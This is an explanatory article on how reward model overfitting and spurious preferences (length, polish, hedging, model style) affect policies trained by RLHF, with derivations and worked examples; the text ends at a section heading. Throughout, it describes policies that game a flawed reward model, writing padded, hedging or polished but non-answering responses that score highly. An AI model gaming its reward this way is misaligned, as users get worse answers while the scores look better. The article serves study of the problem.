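# How reward model overfitting affects the policy trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback

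## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to overfit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Developers first fit a separate model, the reward model, to a large set of these judgements. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

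During reinforcement learning, the reward model grades the policy's answers because people could not grade them all. Training therefore teaches the policy to favour answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A reward model overfits when it learns features that predict the labels in its preference data but not the quality of new responses to new prompts. Researchers use "overfitting" both for memorising particular comparisons and for learning misleading patterns that run through a whole dataset. They also often confuse it with overoptimisation, a failure of the policy's training.

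### From comparisons to a policy

Developers usually start from a language model they have already fine-tuned on example answers. They could collect more examples, but good ones are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Comparing two candidate answers is easier. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system whose approach others followed, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs to compare.

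*Lecture 2* of Lambert's 2026 course on RLHF gives a typical pair of responses. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains Rayleigh scattering, and the other attributes the color to "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator marks the first as better and gives no reason. The first is a better explanation, but it is also four words longer and more formal, and we can't tell from this pair alone which of those features led to the choice.

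The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to response y on prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that an annotator prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

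Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the annotators' choices. For a pair in which the annotator preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), and training minimises its average over all pairs. Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. It then predicts that the annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer with probability σ(2.0 − 0.5) ≈ 0.82. The loss is about 0.20 if the annotator did prefer it, and about 1.70 if the annotator preferred the vague answer.

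This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 2.0 means little by itself. The loss also never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between two scores even after the reward model ranks the pair correctly, through whatever features will widen it. For example, widening the gap on the Rayleigh pair from 1.5 to 5 would cut the loss from 0.20 to 0.007, although the model already ranked that pair correctly.

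The policy comes next. The score it trains on is the proxy reward, so named because it only stands in for quality. Developers do not let the policy chase this score without restraint. They add a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the model from which this stage of training starts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. In words, the policy should earn a high average score while staying close to where it began. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures the distance: it is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes each response than the reference policy did. The coefficient β sets the price. At β = 0.05, a response that the policy has made a hundred times likelier contributes a penalty of 0.05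 × ln 100, or about 0.23. On the scale of the example above that is cheap, so a fairly small error in the scores can pay for a large change in behaviour. (The objective also has an exact solution, which re-weights the reference policy by the scores.)

Developers can put the scores to work in several ways:

- Best-of-n sampling trains nothing: the existing model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.
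- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs, so the reward model takes the annotator's role and marks the higher-scoring response in each pair, and DPO then raises that response's probability relative to the other's, using the reference policy as the baseline.
- Reinforcement learning has the policy write responses and makes the high-scoring ones likelier; proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each update and uses an additional network to estimate what score to expect, while RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compare each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

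Best-of-n and DPO on pairs ranked by the reward model use only the order of its scores, while reinforcement learning methods also use their relative sizes. With any of these methods, the result is the policy that the reward model induces.

### Memorising the training pairs

A reward model with billions of parameters can learn the outcomes of individual comparisons. The symptom is a gap: accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, keeps rising on the training pairs while it stalls or falls on pairs held out of training. (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova measured this gap pair by pair in a study of July 2026.)

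When Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for InstructGPT, they found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset caused overfitting in a single pass. Each response appeared in several pairs, so the model was trained on it repeatedly. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt as one unit. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the same grouping as usual practice. Developers also commonly stop after one pass over the data, or epoch, because a second would repeat every response.

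Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, traced the problem to pairs of options that annotators rarely compared. Their smallest example has three options, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the loss keeps falling as C's score rises above A's, so the gap grows without limit as training continues. A policy that picks the highest-scoring option will then pick C, even though its true reward is 0. If A wins instead, the gap between A and C still grows without limit, although the true gap is 1.

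Their remedy changes the labels during training. After each epoch, the algorithm replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's predicted probability. With a weight of 0.7 on the prediction, the value they used for language models, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. In their theoretical analysis, with suitable step sizes, the scores on often-compared options fit the data before the labels have changed much. For rarely compared options, the labels move towards one half before the scores can fit the data, and the scores stay nearly equal.

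Zhu and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, the score the experiment treats as true quality, and relabelled the data for reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while with smoothing their test loss kept falling. Under PPO, the gold reward of policies trained on the ordinary reward models declined within a few thousand steps, while that of policies trained on the smoothed ones kept growing. The models were small even for 2024. The explanation also covers only noise from thin data, and the researchers acknowledge that bias in the data may also contribute. This matters because smoothing leaves well-covered patterns alone, including any bias that appears in thousands of pairs.

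The custom of training reward models for one epoch has lasted. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, trained its Bradley-Terry models for one epoch on the ground that they are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". But when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained many reward models under controlled conditions for *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight of their eighteen best had run for two epochs. The effect of extra epochs depended largely on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For one base model and dataset, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave benchmark scores of 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9 after one, two and three epochs. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ the scores fell from 55.6 to 52.9 to 49.8. Extra epochs did not inherently harm the policies trained on these reward models either. One epoch looks like little more than a safe default for developers who have not tuned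 the learning rate.

### Learning artifacts that the test pairs share

Held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs. The same language models wrote the responses, and the same annotators judged them, often under the same instructions. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer in the training pairs, they did so in the held-out pairs too.

Length is an artifact when it correlates with the preference labels but doesn't make a response better. Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 65% of pairs. A reward model that only counted words would score 65% on the training pairs and about 65% on the held-out pairs. The gap between the two scores would be close to zero, so a check for memorisation would find none. A score of 65% would also look plausible, because the InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

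It helps somewhat to test a reward model on new annotators as well as new pairs. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new annotators, compared with 72.4% on those in the training groups. This is decent evidence that the reward models had not just learned the quirks of particular annotators. However, it can't rule out that all five groups shared a preference for long or confident answers.

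Such a flaw may show only once a policy trains on the scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately introduced one. In the training data, 80% of the preferences rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded a spurious feature, the use of hedging words. The policy learned to complete its task but hedged excessively, and its answers were correct less often. With only 10% spurious preferences, optimising the hedging reward still degraded performance, though without the blatant hedging. The paper calls this "overfitting to spurious effects", but it has little to do with repeated passes over the data. A reward model can learn the pattern in its first epoch, and stopping early won't remove a pattern that the labels support. Fixing it requires different data or a training method that discounts the spurious feature. Verhoeven and colleagues add that memorised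 shortcuts specific to a dataset can inflate a reward model's test results, so a good score on familiar data may partly reflect those shortcuts.

### Overoptimising a fixed reward

Overoptimisation occurs while the policy is being trained against a fixed reward model. At first, answers improve as the proxy reward (the reward model's score) rises. Past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off or declines.

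In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation by what each measurement compares. Overfitting means good results on one set of data and worse results on another for the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but a higher proxy reward no longer means progress towards the goal. The standard demonstration is a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the data for smaller proxies. Optimising against a proxy raised its own score steadily, while the gold reward peaked and then fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens with best-of-n sampling as well as with reinforcement learning. Strong enough selection on a flawed score can therefore cause overoptimisation even if the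 policy's weights don't change.

Overfitting makes overoptimisation more likely, but either can occur without the other. A reward model may be too simple to represent human preferences, and a policy can exploit the resulting errors even if the reward model memorised nothing. A badly overfitted reward model does little damage when β is large or n is small, because the policy then hardly changes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models of 44 million parameters for five epochs each and optimised against each one separately. The model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, but others with lower losses were. The models were few, very small and similar in loss, so the result shows that validation loss can fail to predict overoptimisation, but not how often it fails.

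Lambert recounts in *Over Optimization* that in 2022 Anthropic split a preference dataset in half, fit one reward model to each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This check catches a policy that exploits chance patterns in one half of the data, but is much less likely to catch one that exploits length, since both reward models would reward length alike.

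### Two ways to judge a reward model

The direct way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its accuracy on test comparisons. In most of RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% usual with two responses. An 8-billion-parameter reward model completes the benchmark in about eight minutes.

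The indirect way is to optimise against the reward model and examine the resulting policy. This is closer to what developers care about, but it takes far more compute. Malik and colleagues could run best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models because each only had to re-rank existing responses, but they ran PPO with 17.

A reward model's performance on validation tests does not reliably predict how well it will work in policy training. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards for robot policies, cites earlier work showing that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one available. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a case among language models in which reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict consistently beat answer-only versions on validation tasks. In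 policy training, that advantage shrank and often reversed.

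## How can a reward model fit its data while ignoring the prompt?

Most preference datasets include each pair of responses under only one prompt. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by scoring the preferred response higher, whether or not it learns how the responses relate to the prompt. In the blue-sky example, the annotator preferred the Rayleigh answer to the vague one, but the dataset doesn't include the same two answers under "Explain it to a three-year-old", where the annotator might prefer the vague one. A reward model that scores the Rayleigh answer above the vague one under every prompt still fits this comparison.

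In principle, a reward model could fit an entire dataset with scores that ignore the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that there are vastly more possible responses than any dataset contains, so different examples typically contain different pairs of responses. A large enough reward model could memorise a high score for each preferred response and a low score for each rejected one, and so rank every training pair correctly without using the prompts.

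A reward model needs a lot of capacity to memorise every response, but it can fit much of its data with little capacity by learning one artifact. In an example from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the longer response wins 80% of pairs, so counting tokens gives 80% accuracy. Favouring the longer response also lowers the loss. A reward model that scores both responses in every pair equally has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If it scores the longer response higher by ln 4, about 1.39, it predicts that the longer response wins 80% of the time, and the loss drops to 0.50. Almost two thirds of the remaining loss comes from the 20% of pairs in which the shorter response won. The reward model can reduce that part by learning what made those responses better, or by memorising them as exceptions.

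### Why ordinary data may not reveal the artifact

Liu and colleagues described the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt X and the two responses Y₁ and Y₂ feed into two quantities:

- The contextual signal S measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other does. It depends on the prompt and both responses.
- The artifact A depends on the two responses alone. It covers length, formatting such as bold type and bullet points, and stock phrases such as "Sure, here is the response:".

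The preference label C equals 1 if the annotator prefers Y₁ and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues assume that S and A capture everything that determines the label, so P(C | X, Y₁, Y₂) = P(C | S, A). An arrow certainly runs from S to C. A developer would like to know whether another runs from A to C, because a good reward model should predict the label as if A had no effect on it.

They prove that ordinary training data cannot always settle this. Leaving out the noise terms, suppose the probability that Y₁ wins is

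σ(β_S · S + β_A · A + α).

If β_A = 0, the artifact has no influence on the label. Now suppose that S and A are perfectly correlated in the dataset, so that A = kS + m for some constants k and m, with k positive. Then

β_S · S + α = (β_S − k) · S + A + (α − m).

The left side gives the artifact a weight of 0, and the right side gives it a weight of 1. Both sides are equal for every pair in the dataset, so they predict the same probabilities and have the same loss, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help distinguish them.

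The two versions make different predictions on new responses. If β_S = 3, k = 2, and α and m are both zero, the two formulas are σ(3S) and σ(S + A). On a training pair with S = 1 and A = 2, both predict that Y₁ wins with probability 0.95. On a new pair where Y₁ is longer but no better, with S = 0 and A = 2, the first formula gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.88.

Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and the proposition is only that the two hypotheses are "not always distinguishable". In the length example, the 20% of pairs won by the shorter response are evidence against a pure length rule. But some difficulty remains when the correlation is below 1. In an ordinary linear regression on two variables with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9. A reward model's task is harder than this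 regression, which assumes that S and A have already been measured. The reward model has to infer both from text, and length is much easier to infer than helpfulness. Developers also can't control for artifacts they haven't thought of.

The proof also depends on each pair of responses appearing with only one prompt. If the same pair appeared with several prompts, S would change with the prompt while A, which doesn't depend on the prompt, stayed fixed, and the correlation could no longer be perfect. Liu and colleagues' remedy uses this fact by adding training examples that combine prompts with responses written for other prompts.

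### Swapping the prompt

The same idea gives a simple test for a finished reward model. Keep a pair of responses, replace the prompt with a random one, and see what happens to the reward gap, the difference between the two scores. Neither response now answers the prompt, so one might expect a gap near zero. (Liu and colleagues label such pairs as ties in their added data.)

Mao and colleagues ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. They took pairs from two of the datasets used to train it and computed each gap under the original prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred around their original values, so the reward model's preference on these pairs came mostly from the responses.

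This result is striking, but it covers only one reward model, and Mao and colleagues show it as a plot of means and standard deviations with no summary number. Because the pairs came from the training data, the test also can't distinguish a model that rewards some artifact in general from one that has memorised scores for particular responses. Either would leave the gap unchanged when the prompt changes.

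### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues then tried to measure how much of each gap ignores the prompt. They write the reward as the sum of a prompt-related reward r₁(x, y) and a prompt-free reward r₂(y). Since the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, they split the gap instead of the scores themselves:

Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂).

In their conference slides, Mao and colleagues explain Δr₂ as the preference the reward model would have if the prompt were unknown. Δr₁ is the extra preference that comes from specifying the prompt.

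Averaging each response's score over many prompts, the obvious way to find the prompt-free part, can mislead because scores under different prompts can be on quite different scales, and a few huge ones can dominate the average. In an example from Mao and colleagues, response y₁ scores a million and y₂ scores 0 under 0.1% of prompts. Under all the others, y₁ scores 0 and y₂ scores 1. The average is 1,000 for y₁ and 0.999 for y₂, so y₁ appears far better, even though the reward model gives y₂ the higher score under 99.9% of prompts.

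Probabilities don't have this problem, since they always lie between 0 and 1. Mao and colleagues therefore define the split through preference probabilities, using mutual information, which measures how much one random variable reveals about another. Each part of the gap gives a random preference label: Δr₁ picks y₁ with probability σ(Δr₁), and Δr₂ picks it with probability σ(Δr₂). They impose two conditions:

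- The label from Δr₁ must reveal nothing about the preference that remains after averaging over prompts.
- The label from Δr₂ must contain no more information about the full preference than about that averaged one.

A useless split also satisfies both conditions. If Δr₁ is infinite and Δr₂ is minus infinity, the labels are constant and carry no information. To exclude this split, Mao and colleagues also make the label from Δr₁ as unpredictable as possible across the dataset.

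They prove that an optimal split exists in which Δr₂ depends only on the responses and, for every pair, σ(Δr₁) averages 1/2 over the plausible prompts. In other words, after subtracting Δr₂, the reward model has no overall preference between the two responses until someone specifies the prompt. Since Δr₁ = Δr − Δr₂, the condition becomes

E_x[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂))] = 1/2.

The left side falls steadily from 1 towards 0 as Δr₂ increases, so only one value of Δr₂ satisfies the equation. A binary search can find it without training another model.

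Suppose a pair has two equally likely prompts, and the gap is 3 under the first and 1 under the second. If scores range from −4 to 4, the search begins with the interval from −8 to 8:

1. At the midpoint, 0, the average is (σ(3) + σ(1))/2, or about 0.84. This is above 1/2, so Δr₂ must be greater than 0.
2. The midpoint of the interval from 0 to 8 is 4, which gives about 0.16, so Δr₂ must be less than 4.
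3. The midpoint of the interval from 0 to 4 is 2, which gives (σ(1) + σ(−1))/2 = 1/2. So Δr₂ = 2.

The first prompt accounts for only 1 of the gap of 3. Under the second, Δr₁ is −1, so the prompt favours y₂, but the prompt-free preference for y₁ outweighs it. In the example with the huge scores, the same equation gives a Δr₂ of about −1, which correctly favours y₂.

The answer depends on which prompts count as plausible. When the responses come from a language model whose weights are available, Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely that model was to write both responses under it. For other datasets, they approximate this by giving the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and dividing the rest equally among the other sampled prompts. The choice of p can matter a good deal. If the first prompt in the example above gets a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, Δr₂ rises from 2 to about 2.56,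 and the prompt then accounts for only 0.44 of the first gap. At p = 1 the whole gap counts as prompt-free, which Mao and colleagues call a pessimistic estimate. For datasets that need this approximation, I would trust Δr₂ to rank pairs by how prompt-free they look, but not to measure what percentage of a reward is prompt-free.

The main limitation Mao and colleagues acknowledge is their assumption that the reward is the sum of r₁ and r₂. A real reward model may combine the two differently, which would make the estimates of both inaccurate, so the researchers do not use the prompt-related reward directly as a score. They tested one alternative, a simulated reward that multiplies a prompt-related term by response length. The split was inexact, but Δr₂ was still lower for most pairs in which the preferred response was shorter, as expected for a reward biased towards length.

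The split can show a reward model picking up an artifact. Mao and colleagues built a dataset from SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit, in which the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs and shorter in 20%. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on it in the usual way. The prompt-related gap grew gradually. The prompt-free gap grew much faster on pairs where the longer response was preferred, and fell on pairs where the shorter one was. So the reward model learned something from the prompts, but it learned to favor longer responses sooner.

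A second experiment put the same responses under two prompts with opposite labels. For a random half of SHP, Mao and colleagues added a copy of each pair with the label reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. The instruction was to give the shortest possible response if the originally preferred response was the longer one, and the longest possible response otherwise. A reward model that ignores the prompt cannot fit both copies, so this data should push it to use the prompt. Ordinary training still produced a gap that came mostly from the prompt-free part, with a strong preference for the responses that annotators had originally rejected. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. Showing a pair under more than one prompt is evidently not always enough to make a reward model use the prompt, at least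 for a model this small.

A reward model can ignore the prompt and still correctly prefer one response over another. A fluent answer is better than a garbled one for nearly any prompt. Responses also tend to reveal what the prompt was, so the model can sometimes judge an answer properly without seeing the question.

### Removing the question

This is clearest in mathematics, because a worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematical reward models trained on labels that mark solutions as correct or incorrect, not on human comparisons. In one experiment, a language model with 7 billion parameters wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters chose the best. The researchers then repeated the selection with parts of the reward model's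 input removed. The table gives the average score over four mathematics benchmarks. Without a reward model, the language model scored 64.4.

| Solutions per problem | Full input | Question removed | First half of solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| 8 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 |

When selecting from 16 solutions, the reward model added 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 without it. When selecting from four, removing the question halved the gain. These differences are small enough for noise to matter. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, selecting from 16 solutions scored 86.0 without the question and 85.4 with it, a difference of three problems.

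The same reward models did respond to a wrong question. When Xu and colleagues gave each solution the question from a different problem, the scores changed more than when they removed the question. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores even more, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They conclude that the reward models mainly check whether the text is consistent. Removing the question creates no inconsistency, but changing its numbers does. This failing differs from a preference for length. The reward model uses the prompt when there is one, but can do most of its ranking from the solution.

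### Reacting to the prompt without changing the ranking

Reward models trained for general helpfulness also give much lower scores to responses paired with the wrong prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six public reward models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to score responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset under their own prompts and under four random ones. The response's own prompt gave the highest of the five scores for 88% to 99% of responses, depending on the reward model, compared with 20% expected by chance. On average, a wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Scores still fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations under related prompts that asked for something else, so the scores depended on more than whether the response matched the prompt's topic.

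This result can be reconciled with the prompt-swap test of Mao and colleagues, which appears to contradict it, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the score of one response, while Mao and colleagues measured the gap between two. Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 0.5 under their own prompt, and −1.0 and −2.5 under a wrong one. Both scores fall by 3 points, so they clearly depend on the prompt, but the gap between them is still 1.5. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that tests based on reward gaps cancel any shift that both responses share. The studies also used different reward models and data, so the fact that this explanation fits both results does not prove it is correct.

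A reward model may reliably give low scores to off-topic answers and still rank two on-topic answers by their length. Training pairs almost always contain two on-topic answers, so the Bradley-Terry loss mainly trains the model to rank those.

The loss ignores any shift in score shared by all the responses to a prompt, but reward models learn useful shifts anyway. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they kept the 30% of all responses with the highest scores. The kept responses had an average helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but average helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33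 points because the shifts had contained information about which prompts had better responses.

Accuracy on pairs does not reflect each prompt's average rating. In a controlled comparison of reward models with 1.7 billion parameters, those trained without that average ranked pairs slightly more accurately than those trained with it (76.1% versus 75.3%), but selected responses rated 0.12 points lower. Whether this affects a policy is unclear. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data selected with and without the shifts and found no difference between the policies.

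Sensitivity to the prompt can also vary between reward models of similar accuracy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different losses. Three of the methods were 74.5% to 75.3% accurate on held-out pairs. Wrong prompts lowered scores by 2.76 standard deviations for the reward models trained to predict ratings, 2.01 for those trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and 1.95 for those trained to predict only which response won.

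### What reward models memorise

None of these tests identifies the features that a reward model relies on in place of the prompt. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by asking which pairs a reward model gets right only if it has trained on them. For each pair, they compared two averages:

counterfactual memorisation = P(correct | pair in training data) − P(correct | pair held out).

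Here P(correct) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If it averages 0.9 when the pair is in the training data and 0.6 when it isn't, the pair's memorisation score is 0.3. To estimate both averages, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 random subsets of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. They split the data by user so that a reward model could not learn a person's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair from the same person.

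They did this for two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. The part of COMMUNITY they used has about 137,000 pairs, and the responses in each pair come from the same language model. Most pairs needed little memorisation, because the reward models predicted them well whether or not they had trained on them. Pairs with high memorisation scores were rare.

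To find out what distinguished them, Verhoeven and colleagues used language models to label each response with 84 features, including its length, emotional tone, politeness and sycophancy. They added information about the users and the models that wrote the responses. They then used a small neural network to predict the results for each pair from the differences between the two responses. The network explained 56% of the variation in training performance on PRISM and 63% on COMMUNITY, and 39% and 33% of the variation in memorisation, respectively. They used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

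One of the strongest predictors was the user's margin, meaning how much better the user rated the preferred response. Reward models did much better on training pairs with large margins, but margin made little difference on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models use their capacity on easy pairs. Ideally they would instead learn general rules for the obvious comparisons and memorise only the difficult ones. A plausible reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap on an already correct pair widens.

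For PRISM, the researchers also used the margin in the training loss, which could by itself produce part of this pattern. But the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where they estimated the margin afterwards from other users' ratings, so the reward model was never trained on it directly.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models gave higher scores to the style of certain language models, which were generally the ones people preferred too. This shortcut works for most pairs but fails when a usually weaker model gives the better answer. On those pairs, performance dropped moderately if the reward model had trained on them and substantially if it had not. The reward models had apparently learned a general preference for certain language models and memorised the exceptions. Because a language model's style is visible in its responses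 whatever the prompt, relying on style can raise a reward model's accuracy without helping it judge an answer to a particular question.

COMMUNITY had no such differences between writers within a pair, and the reward models instead memorised a feature of the users. They performed much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which suggests that the reward models had learned patterns created by how the dataset was assembled.

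On held-out pairs, the reward models also relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and whether the response complied with the request. Compliance depends on the prompt, so not every shortcut in the study ignores the prompt.

The evidence is correlational, since Verhoeven and colleagues did not alter the features to see whether the scores changed. They repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family and reached the same conclusions. They did not train a policy, so the study cannot show which of these shortcuts a policy would exploit.

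## What does policy training do with a preference that ignores the prompt?

If a reward model prefers certain responses regardless of the prompt, policy training multiplies the odds of those responses by the same factor on every prompt. The factor grows exponentially as β shrinks, so a preference that barely reduces the reward model's accuracy can still determine most of what the policy writes.

### The optimal policy

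The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on agents whose weights are hidden, includes a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

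Putting this in place of r in the objective makes π_ref cancel and leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy gives the prior probability of each response, and exp(r(x, y)/β) acts as the evidence for it. On this reading, a bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt adds the same evidence on every prompt, whether or not it is relevant.

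Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes Z(x):

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) · exp(Δr/β).

Here Δr is the reward gap, which Mao and colleagues split into a prompt-related part Δr₁ and a prompt-free part Δr₂. The exponential therefore becomes exp(Δr₁/β) · exp(Δr₂/β), and the second factor is the same for every prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to any response with bullet points. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a bulleted response by e⁵, or about 148. On a prompt where the policy would otherwise use bullets 1% of the time, it now uses them 60% of the time. If the rate would otherwise be 0.01%, it rises to 1.5%.

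A bonus that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy. If the reward model adds c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, the factor exp(c(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x), and cancels. This applies to the per-prompt shifts that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found useful for selecting data. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) relied on the same cancellation in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so DPO can fit a policy to comparisons without computing it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant does change the policy, just as dividing β by that constant would.

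### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives one of two responses to a prompt. Response A answers the question and has a true reward of 1. Response B is polished but doesn't answer the question, so its true reward is 0. The reward model correctly scores A at 1 but scores B at 1.5. The reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%.

The learned reward favours B by 0.5, so training multiplies B's odds by exp(0.5/β):

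| Policy | Share of B | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 15% | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 45% | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 94% | 1.47 | 0.06 |

At β = 0.1, the policy almost always fails to address the question, while its learned reward has risen by 40%. The KL penalty did not prevent this because the change increased the penalty by only about 0.20 and the learned reward by 0.42.

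The reward model might still score well on a test set. If it misranks only pairs like A and B, and these make up a tenth of the test set, its accuracy is 90%. Such pairs may be even rarer in tests, since test pairs usually contain two on-topic answers. But the policy can write something like B on any prompt.

The example is harsh in that no response is both polished and correct. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for answering the question and 1.5 for polish, so that a polished correct response C scores 2.5. If the reference policy writes C even 1% of the time, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy writes C almost always, and the bias towards polish does no harm. If the reference policy writes C only once in a million responses, the optimal policy still gives B 78% of the probability and C only 17%. In practice, training would probably never sample C.

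*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) generalizes this point. If the learned reward equals true quality, the optimal policy is at least as good as the reference policy for every β. Adding a spurious feature to the reward multiplies the probability of responses at each quality level by a factor that depends on how common the feature is at that level. If the feature is equally common among good and bad responses, the factor is constant and cancels, so the policy's style changes but its quality still rises. If the feature is more common among bad responses, the factor favors them, and this effect can outweigh the reward for quality as β shrinks. A preference for length or polish is therefore most damaging where the easiest way to satisfy it is to write a worse answer, for example by padding.

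### How training finds overrated responses

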